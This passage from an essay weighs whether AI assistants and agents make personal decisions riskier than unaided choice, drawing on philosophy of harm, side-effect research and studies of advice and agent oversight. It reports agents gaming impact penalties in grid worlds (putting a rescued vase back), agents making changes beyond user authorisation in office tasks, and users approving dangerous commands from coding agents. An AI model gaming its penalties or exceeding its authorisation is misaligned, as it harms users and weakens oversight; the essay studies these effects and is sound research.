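Norcross responds to the problems with harm more radically, by holding that an act is harmful only relative to an alternative that the conversation makes salient. He thinks no act harms anyone in a deeper sense. *Some Acts Really Harm* defends the standard account against him. Aaron Thieme, in *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, keeps the counterfactual approach but argues that a situation raises a practical question about what is good for someone, and that only some alternative acts are relevant to answering it.

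Thieme's idea suggests how to choose among the five baselines. The job-seeker is deciding whom to ask, so she should compare the assistant with the friend if she has one, and with deciding alone if she doesn't. Developers are deciding which version to release, so they should compare it with the other versions they could offer. A government considering a ban has to think about a world without assistants. The baseline argument applies to a user with nobody else to ask, but it doesn't automatically apply to the other cases.

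### Baselines in research on side effects

AI researchers met the same problem when they tried to stop artificial agents from causing damage that nobody had thought to forbid. A common proposal is to subtract a penalty from the reward that the agent learns to maximise:

total reward = task reward − β × (distance between the actual state and a baseline state)

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) tests three baseline states in small simulated grid worlds. The number β sets how much side effects count.

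A starting-state baseline penalizes the agent for any difference from the world as it was at the beginning, whoever caused it. In one test, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. The agent could reach its goal just as quickly without touching the dish, but under two of the three distance measures it took the sushi off the belt, because the customer would have changed the world by eating it. An assistant judged this way would be held responsible for every change in the job-seeker's life since she first asked it a question, including the closure of her old firm. It would also have a reason to discourage her from taking either job.

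An inaction baseline compares the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start. This baseline is close to unaided choice, and it makes the assistant responsible only for the 17 decisions it changed. But it penalises good changes along with bad ones. Krakovna and colleagues gave an agent a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. An assistant with the same incentive might talk someone out of the wrong job and then let her go back to it. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) concludes that the measure of distance must take some account of whether a change is good or bad.

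They also distinguish an agent that does nothing from one that nobody deployed, since an agent's mere presence can affect what happens. An assistant that says nothing about the two offers may still have stopped the job-seeker from calling her friend, because she was waiting for its answer.

Stepwise inaction compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. This stops the agent from putting the vase back, but it creates another problem, which Krakovna described on the forum LessWrong under the name Vika (2020), in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*. An agent accelerates a car along a road where a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. It is penalized for the predicted collision when it accelerates, whether or not it later brakes. Once the car is moving, doing nothing leads to the collision, so the agent gains nothing by stopping. If the assistant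 persuades the job-seeker on Monday that salary matters most, and she asks it on Friday to draft her acceptance, saying nothing on Friday would still leave her in the wrong job. The stepwise baseline would count Monday's persuasion against the assistant but give it no reason to correct the mistake on Friday.

Doing nothing can also be dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues observe that an agent driving on a winding road would crash if it stopped acting, so under the stepwise baseline it gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would spill in the crash too. An assistant's inaction likewise becomes more dangerous as a person hands over more to it. If it manages her correspondence with both employers, she could lose both offers if it stopped replying, and almost any advice looks good compared with that.

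A more recent test judges AI models by what the user has permitted. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 leading models 201 office tasks and recorded changes that went beyond the user's authorisation. These occurred in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Permission is easier to check than a hypothetical history, but it does little to protect people who do not know their own needs, such as the job-seeker, who authorised every step that led her to the wrong city.

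### Is preferring unaided choice a bias?

Someone might prefer the 20% chance of a wrong choice to the 15% chance simply because people have always decided without AI. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) defines status quo bias as an irrational preference for how things are. It cites a study in which Californians chose among combinations of electricity price and reliability. Among those with very reliable service, 60.2% preferred what they had and 5.7% preferred the cheaper, less reliable service of another group. In that other group, 58.3% preferred their own service and 5.8% preferred the more reliable one.

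Bostrom and Ord propose a test for status quo bias, which they apply to the enhancement of human intelligence. Anyone who thinks it would be bad either to increase or to reduce some quantity should explain why the present amount happens to be the best. The test can also apply to criticism of AI advice. Few people would want the job-seeker's friends to stop giving advice, so anyone who objects to more help with decisions must explain why people now receive just the right amount.

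Bostrom and Ord accept several answers to their test. A quantity may be near its best value because it has adapted to its surroundings, or changing it may cost too much or be too risky. The first answer could apply here, because people have had a lifetime of practice in discounting a brother's advice and much less in discounting a program's. A critic can also object to the source of the help rather than the amount. It is consistent to want more advice from many different people and less from a single company, so this view passes the test.

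A second version of the test accounts for the drawbacks of change itself. Bostrom and Ord imagine that a poison in the water supply dulls everyone's intelligence and that a permanent treatment exactly makes up for it. Years later the poison disappears. If nobody would then want to undo the treatment, they argue, there was a strong case for using it even without the poison. In the job-seeker's case, suppose her friend goes abroad, the chance of a wrong choice rises from 12% to 20%, and the assistant brings it down to 15%. If she would consult both when the friend comes back, and choose better as a result, she had a reason to use the assistant all along. If having the assistant means she no longer rings her friend, she should give it up. The test does not settle the matter by itself, because the answer depends on whether the assistant adds to other help or replaces it.

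Defenders of the baseline argument may also be biased. A 20% chance of a wrong choice happens to be the result of how people decided before assistants, and nobody would have picked it as a target. It makes sense to measure changes from that figure, but it isn't good just because it is the old one.

### When the unaided option disappears

Bostrom and Ord distinguish two meanings of "status quo": the present level of something, and whatever will happen if nobody intervenes. For AI assistants, the two can differ, because more people may start using them if nobody intervenes.

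Some advantages vanish once everyone has them. Bostrom and Ord quote two writers on genetic enhancement, Søren Holm and Kean Birch, who argue that parents gain nothing by raising their children's intelligence if all other parents do the same. Applying for jobs can work like this. If 100 equally good applicants compete for ten posts, each has a 10% chance. The first applicant to use an assistant might raise her chance to 15%. When everyone uses one, the chance is about 10% again, but someone who still writes her own application might have only 5%. Using an assistant now appears to double an applicant's chances, although it only restores the chance she had before anybody used one. Bostrom and Ord reply that much of the value of intelligence is not competitive, since cures for diseases help everyone. Much advice is not competitive either, because one person can find a job that suits her without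 leaving anyone else in the wrong one.

But other people's assistants can make it harder to choose well without one. Employers who expect a quick reply may give candidates a day to decide instead of a week, which might raise the job-seeker's chance of choosing wrongly on her own from 20% to 28%. The assistant's added risk would then fall from −0.5 to −1.3, even though its advice would be no better. Her friend, out of practice at giving advice, may ask the same assistant and pass on its answer, so asking the friend would also carry a 15% chance of error.

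Danaher's reassurance that nobody has to use an assistant is weaker in these conditions, because refusing now makes a wrong choice more likely. In the example, each person is right to use an assistant, since the chance of a wrong choice is 15% with one and 28% without. Yet on average they would have done slightly better in the world without assistants, where three in four asked a knowledgeable friend and the average chance of a wrong choice was 14%. Only the quarter who decided alone in that world, with a 20% chance of a wrong choice, do better with the assistant.

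## Do people decide better with an assistant than without one?

An ideal experiment would take a few thousand people with a decision like the job-seeker's, let a random half consult an assistant, keep the other half away from AI, and ask everyone two years later whether they are glad of their choice. The studies that come closest each leave out part of this. Some give both groups a chatbot, some measure moods or ratings instead of decisions, and the only one that covers a whole lifetime uses simulated people. How much we can learn from them about added risk depends largely on the comparison group.

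### Advice on personal problems

People act on what assistants tell them. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 UK adults talk with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Each participant first picked health, careers or relationships and answered 16 questions about that part of their life. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to nine groups. In eight of them, the chatbot gave advice on the chosen topic, under instructions that varied how cautious, practical and personalised the advice should be. The ninth, a control group, chatted with it about their hobbies.

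Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those in the advice groups said they had followed the advice. People were somewhat less likely to follow advice about careers than about health. Even when the advice was consequential, hard to reverse and slow to carry out, more than 60% said they had followed it.

Discussing a personal problem with an assistant seems to have had no lasting effect on people's well-being. Right after the conversation, they felt slightly worse than people who had discussed a hobby, but by the follow-up the two groups' well-being no longer differed.

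The controls had talked to the same chatbot, which weakens this result as support for the baseline argument. Many of them also got advice, about their hobbies, and 59.5% said they had followed it. The trial shows that advice on a personal problem did no more for well-being than a casual chat with the same program, but it does not test advice against unaided choice. The hobby group may still be a better stand-in for unaided people than it first appears. Its members had also just answered 16 questions about their own lives, and the lift they got from chatting had faded by the follow-up. However, the trial had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show how these people would have fared without one over the same weeks.

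People who followed the advice reported a greater improvement in well-being than people who ignored it. This was equally true of advice about hobbies, so the more likely explanation is that people who are ready to change something, or who like to report positive things, tend to say both that they took the advice and that they feel better.

An average could also hide a minority whom the advice harmed. Luettgau and colleagues checked for this with short screening questionnaires for depression and anxiety, and found that about 6–8% of participants in every group got markedly worse, whatever they had talked about. That is mildly reassuring, but the researchers filtered out potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them. The filter blocked at least one such reply for 22 participants, and an ordinary chatbot might not have had that protection. Three weeks is also a short time, and the job-seeker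 would probably not have moved yet.

### Trials with people who had no AI

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) included people who decided alone. Participants entered a lottery for a real £97 prize and chose beforehand how much of it they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, discuss it with another participant, or decide without advice. Each group had roughly 140 people.

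People who consulted the chatbot gave £25.80 on average, those who consulted a person gave £28.30, and those who decided alone gave £30.40. None of the differences was statistically significant, but this is only weak evidence that the chatbot made no difference. The margin of error for its effect runs from a reduction of about £10 to an increase of about £1. The groups were also treated differently, because only people with an adviser had to state a provisional amount first.

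Most people ended the conversation close to where they had begun. Of about 290 who had a human or chatbot adviser, five changed their donation by more than £50. One reason may be that the chatbot adapted to the person it was talking to. When the researchers put the donation question to the model directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. In the conversations where it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. An assistant that moves towards its user's view will tend to leave her decision unchanged. The baseline argument would be right about such an assistant, but the assistant would not help someone whose view is mistaken.

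The experiment also measures only influence, not whether anybody chose badly, since no particular donation is the wrong one. An adviser with no influence on a decision adds no risk to it, so the result is some evidence that people decide about equally well with or without an assistant when the choice is small and they already have a view. It is weaker evidence about large choices on which they have no view, which are the kind that people in Luettgau and colleagues' trial had asked for help with.

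A trial by Serena Soh and colleagues is closer to the job-seeker's situation. Young adults in the United States spent four days reflecting on their careers, either in conversation with GPT-4o or by typing answers to nearly identical questions in a plain survey form. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) reports the results and analyses the conversations. In the larger of the trial's two studies, which 224 people completed, those who had talked to the AI ended up less committed to their career plans, more doubtful, and with a weaker sense that their lives had meaning and purpose than those who had written alone. These differences were small, at 0.04 to 0.08 on a standardised scale.

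The effect on well-being was a loss, but the doubt is harder to classify, because the trial measured how settled people felt and did not follow them for long enough to find out whether their careers suited them. If the job-seeker is about to take the wrong job, an assistant that makes her less sure helps her. The AI's users were also exploring a wider range of careers a month later. The difference, 0.13, was larger than any of those that counted against the AI. Someone who is still exploring has more chance of noticing what she left out.

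Nepal and colleagues then coded what the AI did in all 17,930 turns of the conversations. The survey form had one prompt for each decision, while the AI asked again when people hesitated. The people it pressed most often had the most doubt at the end of the study. People who were already doubtful might have hesitated more and therefore been pressed more. The researchers don't make a firm causal claim, but they consider the pressure the most likely explanation. The AI also followed instructions that are easy to check, such as a limit on the length of its replies, but almost never followed an instruction to challenge people gently.

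That last finding lends some support to Dai's objection about users who do not know how they want help. The participants had not asked the AI to challenge them, and its designers had not intended it to avoid doing so. It did not challenge them by default, and this seems to have served them slightly worse than a blank form did. People who used the form were not entirely unaided either, because somebody had written good questions for it. The right test of an assistant may be whether it helps people more than a simple list of questions does.

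### A lifetime of financial advice

Financial decisions are easier to study because researchers can add up the results. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) estimated what would happen to people who followed GPT-5.2's financial advice every year of their adult lives. They first asked 1,000 US adults to write three messages to an AI adviser, one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend and one asking how to invest. After checks, they kept the messages of 952 people.

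They then created 1,000 simulated people who start work at 22 with no savings, retire at 65 and die by 90. For each simulated year, the procedure has five steps:

1. The computer notes the person's age, income, employment and savings.
2. It draws at random a set of messages from a survey respondent of similar age, income and employment, and replaces the figures in them with the simulated person's own.
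3. GPT-5.2 reads the messages and replies with advice of up to 200 words.
4. A second model turns the advice into dollar amounts to spend, to save and to put into each type of investment.
5. The simulation draws the year's luck, including pay rises, job losses and market returns, and works out what the person has at the start of the next year.

In the paper's example, a simulated 26-year-old takes home $62,223 and has $24,380 saved. The messages come from a real 25-year-old who wanted to go out more without giving up their savings. GPT-5.2 recommended an emergency fund, automatic investing and a separate account for fun. The second model converted this advice into $44,378 to spend and $17,845 to save.

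The simulated people did much better than the respondents on the measures that economists usually recommend. In every age group, more than a fifth of respondents had less than $10,000 in financial wealth, while virtually all the simulated people had more than that by age 30. A third of respondents owned no shares, but almost all the simulated people owned some, mostly through diversified funds. They also reduced the proportion of their wealth in shares from about age 45, in line with standard theory. Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar results.

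But these gains assume that people follow the advice perfectly. The study compares simulated people who never lapse with real people who do, and a simulated person who always kept a resolution to save might also come out well ahead, even without advice from an AI. A calculation that applied the advice only once, to each respondent's actual finances, raised the proportion who owned shares by 5 to 10 percentage points, whereas in the lifetime simulation nearly everyone came to own them. The respondents were also not a group without AI, since 48% had used it for financial advice or information in the previous three months.

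De Silva told Blumberg (2026, *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice*) that AI guidance is better than the way many people decide, such as by talking to friends and family or doing simple internet searches. The paper supports this only indirectly, because its data cover how people behaved after whatever advice they had received and include no advice from friends.

Where people can overrule the assistant, the results may differ from the simulation in either direction. Choukhmane and colleagues cite early data from an AI investment adviser, in which investors acted on its recommendations but those who intervened more earned less for the risk they took. This is only a correlation, but it casts some doubt on the premise that being able to correct an assistant protects the user, because some corrections may make things worse.

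### How self-ignorance gets into the question

An assistant learns about its user mainly from what she writes, so anything she leaves out or gets wrong can affect the advice. Choukhmane and colleagues measured this by rerunning the simulation with messages from only one group of people at a time. The economy, pay rises and job losses stayed the same, and only the messages and the assistant's answers changed.

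Messages from people who got at least one of five financial literacy questions wrong led to 4.1% ($46,000) less wealth at age 60 than messages from people who got all five right, mainly because the model advised them to hold fewer shares. Messages from people who had not recently used AI for financial advice led to 5.7% ($100,000) less than messages from people who had, mainly because the model advised them to save less. Messages from women led to 4.1% ($60,000) less than messages from men, again mostly because the model advised them to hold fewer shares.

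The gap between men and women could come from what they wrote or from how the model treats them. To separate the two, the researchers took the messages that did not reveal the writer's gender and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. The model recommended 1.50 percentage points less in diversified shares that year when a woman's message had a woman's label than when a man's message had a man's label. About two-thirds of this gap (0.96 points) came from what people wrote, and the rest (0.54 points) came from the model giving different advice when only the label changed.

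The women may still have known their own needs. More of them mentioned debt and safe places to keep money, and a person with debts and a family may have good reason to avoid shares and accept less wealth at 60 in return for safety. The evidence that people do not know their own needs is stronger for financial literacy, because the survey had tested what people knew, but even there a cautious message may express a real dislike of risk. An assistant cannot easily tell from the text alone whether the writer has a settled preference or lacks knowledge, and the two call for opposite responses.

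When a message mentioned inflation, recession or a similar topic, the model also recommended saving about 4 percentage points more of the writer's income than it did for similar people who had not mentioned one. Someone who had read the news that morning might therefore get different advice than they would have the day before. Even when the researchers submitted the same messages five times, the recommended proportion of shares typically varied by 6.5 percentage points, several times the gap between men and women.

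The assistant also covered some of what people didn't ask about. Only 6% of respondents mentioned keeping money within easy reach, but 84% of the answers did, usually by recommending an emergency fund. This is the study's best evidence for the optimistic side of the baseline argument. A person who has never thought about losing her job still gets the advice, because nearly everyone who loses a job needs cash. The job-seeker's equivalent would be a reminder about her friends, and whether an assistant would offer one depends on how standard that advice is.

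### When the average hides a loss

Unlike simulated people, real people can misapply advice, as a field experiment with small-business owners in Kenya showed. The researchers gave a random group access to an assistant built on GPT-4, now an old model, and gave the control group an ordinary business guide. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports that the average effect on revenues and profits was indistinguishable from zero.

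The average combined gains for stronger businesses with losses for weaker ones. Revenues and profits rose by 15% among owners whose businesses had been in the top half beforehand and fell by nearly 10% among those in the bottom half, according to the researchers' own account of the experiment, *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). They attribute the difference to the owners' choices, not to better advice for the stronger businesses.

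This is the strongest evidence here of an assistant leaving people worse off, because it concerns real decisions and money and includes a control group without the assistant. There was no harm on average, but the people who had been doing worst lost out, which is the pattern that would most weaken the baseline argument. The owner of a struggling business does not necessarily lack self-knowledge, since she may know exactly what she needs and be unable to afford it. But when an assistant offers several sensible suggestions, the user still has to pick the one that fits her case, and that takes judgment she may have hoped the assistant would provide.

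### Medical questions

Some health advice is plainly wrong, so a chatbot's errors can be counted, but the count shows added risk only when compared with how people decide without the chatbot. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of how chatbots advise patients on seeking care, cites a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of written cases that described a clear emergency, and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have treated at home. These results are poor, and many people use chatbots for health information (32% of US adults in a 2026 poll had done so in the past year). Even so, following the tool in those emergencies would make people safer if they would underrate 60% of them on their own, and less safe if they would underrate only 30%.

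A large trial on Google's health app also leaves open whether an assistant helps people more than a handwritten list. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes how 5,960 US adults were offered help preparing for a doctor's appointment. Those who used a purpose-built assistant said they felt prepared and knew what to ask more often than the control group, who had a chatbot with minimal instructions. The results can therefore help a developer choose which version to release.

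*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports a more direct test, using 736 paired decisions by 46 physicians who assess skin conditions. The researchers did not warn them that the model would be wrong on some of the questions. The model's help made the physicians more accurate overall. It improved more decisions than it worsened, so in the baseline argument's terms it reduced risk. But it also led the physicians to rely on it when it was wrong, and they did not reliably catch the bad advice even though they were trained and working in their own field.

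### What the assistant replaces

If the job-seeker would otherwise have asked somebody, the assistant has to give better advice than that person would. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 50 requests for help from an online forum about self-discipline and compared the most popular replies from strangers with answers by GPT-4o and GPT-5. Teachers, counsellors, fitness coaches and others used to giving advice judged the answers without knowing the source. They ranked both models above the top-voted human reply, and by a wider margin when they considered long-term benefit. They also preferred GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5 on most measures, which suggests that newer models don't always give better personal advice.

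The judges predicted which advice would work, but nobody tested whether it did. Maier and colleagues' experiment gives a reason for caution. Their participants also rated the chatbot much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but they gave about the same amount to charity. It is also easier to give better advice than a popular stranger than to give better advice than a friend who has known the job-seeker for years.

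It is hard to say how often an assistant displaces such a friend, but *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports signs that it happens. The researchers paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and blocked access through their browsers. Most participants used the assistant for practical tasks and seldom for company, but those who gave it up for two weeks became less lonely than the one-day group, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and met more people in person. The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after the ban ended. Their mood and wider well-being did not change significantly.

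When the researchers asked the two-week group how their social lives had changed, 7.7% of the answers mentioned turning to other people for help or company that they would otherwise have sought from AI. In the invented example with the knowledgeable friend, the assistant added risk only if more than 62.5% of its users had replaced such a friend with it. The 7.7% is far below that, but it counts only people who mentioned the change in answer to an open question, so the true figure is probably higher. The study did not measure whether people's decisions got better or worse.

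It does reveal a harm that a comparison of decisions would miss. Suppose the assistant advises the job-seeker exactly as well as her friend would have. Her choices are no worse, but she has had one fewer conversation with her friend, and she turned out to need friends. The effect is small, at a tenth of a standard deviation, and a fifth of the participants dropped out before the end, more of them from the one-day group. Still, this harm could accumulate without any single piece of advice being bad.

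### Economic theory and a person's own needs

The gains in these studies are clearest when an outsider can check the result, such as a diagnosis or a savings balance. When the outcome is how people feel about their own lives, the differences are mostly small, and some favor having an assistant while others favor going without one. Assistants may be less useful for these outcomes, which would fit Christiano's concern that AI has a greater advantage on tasks with quick feedback. Or they may be just as useful, but researchers have no good way to detect it within a few weeks.

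With a financial benchmark, researchers avoid this difficulty by defining in advance what is good for people. Choukhmane and colleagues used a theory that assumes a person wants to spread spending sensibly over her life and dislikes risk to a certain degree. This is a reasonable assumption about most people's money, and it allows exact comparisons. But even by this standard, following the advice was not always an improvement. When simulated people lost their jobs and about half their income, the model's advice was to cut spending by a similar proportion, although they had savings to cover such a loss. In retirement, more than 98% of its recommended withdrawals were at or below 4% of a person's wealth, a popular rule of thumb, whereas under the theory almost everyone should have withdrawn more.

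The researchers summarised this by calculating how patient somebody would have to be for the advice to suit them. Economists measure patience with a discount factor, the weight a person gives to next year's well-being compared with this year's, which is normally a little below 1. The discount factor that best fit the advice was 1.034. That describes someone who cares more about next year than this one, and still more about the year after, which few people do. The researchers suggest that the model may overstate its advice to allow for people falling short of it. If so, the advice is wrong for anyone who follows it exactly, as everybody in the simulation did.

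When the researchers replaced the public's messages with their own structured message, which gave all the relevant facts and asked for professional life-cycle planning, the figure fell to 0.990 and the advice after a job loss improved. So the model could do better when told what to consider. Ordinary users had not told it this, presumably because they did not know they should.

The message from the 25-year-old shows how far a benchmark can be from a person's needs. The writer had around $80,000 saved and wanted to enjoy life more, but admitted to finding it hard to justify spending money. The simulation kept the words but changed the savings to $24,380, less than a third of the original amount, and counted every further dollar saved as progress towards wealth at 60. An adviser who helped the writer retire with a million dollars might have made it even harder for them to spend.

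## Do people still notice and correct their mistakes in time?

The 25-year-old who found it hard to spend money could live with that habit for a while, because after a year of saving too much, the money is still in the bank. People who misjudge their own needs without an AI's help can often recover for similar reasons. They carry out their plans slowly, feel the results as they go, hear what others think and change course. If the job-seeker decides on her own that prestige matters most, she still has to give notice, find a flat and tell her friends that she is leaving. Each step takes days or weeks, and any of them may make her reconsider.

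An assistant that only compares two job offers leaves people most of their usual chances to notice and correct a mistake. An AI agent may leave them fewer, because it carries out tasks itself by running programs, sending messages or buying things. The job-seeker could ask an agent to accept the offer, end her lease and book a removal van, and it might do all three within hours, before she has had time to reconsider.

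### A model of speed and correction

Suppose that someone acts on a mistaken aim until she notices the mistake. Then:

choices made on the mistaken aim = choices per day × days until she notices

If she makes one such choice a week and notices after eight weeks, she has made eight. If an assistant makes 20 a day for her and she still takes eight weeks to notice, it has made 1,120. To keep the total to eight, she would have to notice within 9.6 hours.

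The model treats all choices as equally harmful, which can overstate the harm the assistant does. Many of its 20 daily choices may be as minor as which removal firm to ask for a quote. It makes choices 140 times as fast as she does, so if each did 1/140 of the harm, the total would be the same. Its speed adds risk when each choice does more than 1/140 of the harm of one of hers.

In the model, noticing a mistake also takes a fixed number of days, but some mistakes become obvious after a certain number of results. A woman who has an agent answer her messages in a breezy tone might need eight puzzled replies to realise the tone is wrong. At 20 messages a day, she could have those replies by evening, having sent no more bad messages than if she had written them herself. Loneliness after a move, by contrast, takes months to set in, however quickly the agent books the van. Speed is therefore most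 dangerous when people take a long time to feel the results, as they often do when they are wrong about their own needs.

An assistant could also help its user notice sooner, for instance by asking after a month how she spends her evenings. But even if this halved the delay to 28 days, the agent would still make 560 choices before she noticed. A reminder helps much more if it comes before the agent starts.

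### Choices that cannot be undone

Noticing a mistake is worth less if it is too late to reverse the choice. If a share *q* of the choices is irreversible, the number that no later correction can repair is:

irreversible mistakes = choices per day × days until she notices × *q*

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives one estimate of *q*. Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to classify nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built. About 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Applying that share to the 1,120 choices gives about nine irreversible mistakes, slightly more than the unaided person's total number of mistaken choices.

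This is only a rough illustration. Sending an email can't be undone, but it may do no harm. Almost half the actions in the sample were software engineering, where developers usually keep earlier versions of their work. An agent managing someone's money and correspondence would presumably take irreversible steps more often. Many choices are also reversible only for a while. The job-seeker can probably withdraw her resignation the next morning, but not after her employer has hired somebody else.

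Someone has to stop an irreversible mistake before it happens. The baseline argument relies on the user to do this, since one of its premises is that she can question, correct or ignore the assistant.

### How closely people watch their agents

The best evidence on whether users notice and correct their mistakes in time comes from software developers, who were the first to use agents widely. They ought to supervise agents well, because they understand the work and can test the results.

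Most users get frequent chances to step in. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the median turn (the work between one stop and the next) lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th-percentile turn grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of coding sessions that developers agreed to share, the same agent's turns had a median of about 20 seconds and a 99.9th percentile of 55 minutes.

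Heavy users run several agents at once. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*. On one day in June, the median OpenAI employee who used it had agents running for 2.5 hours. An employee at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of agent work in an average day, which is possible only with several agents working at once. In a single week, 28.6% of the company's users had five or more running at once at some point. About two-thirds of users outside OpenAI never ran more than one at a time. But according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), 25.6% of a sample of individual users outside the company had asked for at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours.

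An agent can do a lot in a short turn. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions and found that each prompt set off around 10 actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. A typical session had about four prompts, so 20 choices a day is a low figure for an agent, although many of these actions are small, such as opening a file. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. So people mostly control the aim, but if the aim is mistaken, the agent makes most of the detailed decisions about how to pursue it.

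As developers gain experience, they check fewer actions in advance. Anthropic's data on Claude Code show that new users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching for trouble. That may be a sensible way to supervise work that users can stop and repair, but it is less suitable for irreversible actions, because an interruption can come too late.

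Developers do not seem to reserve their attention for dangerous actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. More than half (57%) said they watched the output and intervened when needed. But 64% often approved at least one of the listed types of action without close review. The list included reading secret files and running destructive commands. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was still 61%. Developers who gave agents more freedom also tended to approve actions with less scrutiny, and they did not make up for it with other safeguards.

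Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks. Partway through, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and Anthropic has since made that check the default on most of its plans.

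The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. Even so, the gap is large. The result weakens the premise that the power to refuse protects users, since most people did not refuse when they needed to. But it also lets a defender of the baseline argument point to software as a better safeguard, since it can stop many irreversible actions that a tired user would approve.

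But neither safeguard does much to help people who are wrong about their own needs. The automated check flags actions that are destructive or depart from what the user intends. If the job-seeker sincerely asks an agent to accept the better-paid job, accepting it matches her intention. Human supervisors mostly look for the same kind of fault. The developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or had changed more than they asked (51%). Only 5% of the 500,000 interruptions that Anthropic classified were to change the requirements midway, the common category closest to a user realising that she had asked for the wrong thing.

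*SWE-chat* provides weak evidence that people reconsider their goals less often when they delegate. Users changed their goals partway through 4.6% of the sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code that they kept, compared with 8.0% of other sessions. People with settled goals may simply delegate more, so delegation may not be the cause. But the difference is also what we would expect if people discover that a goal is wrong partly by doing the work themselves. Users still objected to the agent's work after about 46% of their prompts, and did so about as often when it wrote nearly all the code.

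People are more critical when they see a whole plan. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed, but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action. Most of those single actions were probably harmless, so the difference in care is smaller than the difference in rejection rates. Still, a plan shows people the main consequences together before any of them has happened. The job-seeker might approve an email, a lease form and a van booking one after another, but hesitate over a plan that began with her leaving the city where all her friends live.

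It is less clear how often agents ask for guidance. Anthropic found that on complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. In *SWE-chat*, it asked in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of turns. In Anthropic's data, Claude Code most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches, which helps a user who knows what she wants to achieve but is less likely to make her question that goal.

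### Friends as an outside check

Someone who misses her own mistake may hear about it from a person who knows her. Suppose a friend's remark makes her notice after two weeks instead of eight. She then makes 2 mistaken choices instead of 8 without an assistant, and 280 instead of 1,120 with the fast one. The remark prevents 6 mistaken choices in the first case and 840 in the second, so the faster the assistant, the more she depends on people who will tell her she is wrong.

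Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, report some evidence that regular AI advice can make people less inclined to ask for advice. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. They randomly assigned each participant to one of three versions of the chatbot: one kept nothing from one day to the next, one received summaries of the earlier conversations, and one received a profile based on a long survey the participant had filled in beforehand. Before and after the five days, participants rated how comfortable they would be asking a chatbot, an acquaintance, a friend or an expert for advice.

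People whose chatbot had no personalisation, and those whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations, became less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts. The survey group's comfort with asking friends and experts stayed about the same. That group ended up 0.29 standard deviations more comfortable with experts than the group without personalisation, and 0.25 more comfortable with friends, though the difference for friends was not statistically significant. Overall, participants finished the study more comfortable asking the chatbot than asking any of the humans. Over time, they also found the chatbot more competent and became more willing to act on its advice.

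Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot working from a large file of survey answers seems more like a machine, so people are less likely to treat it as a substitute for a friend. A chatbot that recalls yesterday's conversation behaves more like a person. This is plausible, but the study did not test it directly.

All three groups used a chatbot, so the study cannot show how people's comfort would have changed without one. Five days of thinking about boundaries and strained relationships might make anyone more wary of confiding in friends. The researchers also measured only comfort, not whom people went on to ask. Still, the result fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that people who gave up AI assistants for two weeks met others more often. The two studies make it risky to assume that the job-seeker's friends will go on correcting her. The survey group's result suggests that the loss is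 not inevitable and depends partly on how developers design the assistant.

### When technology moves faster than understanding

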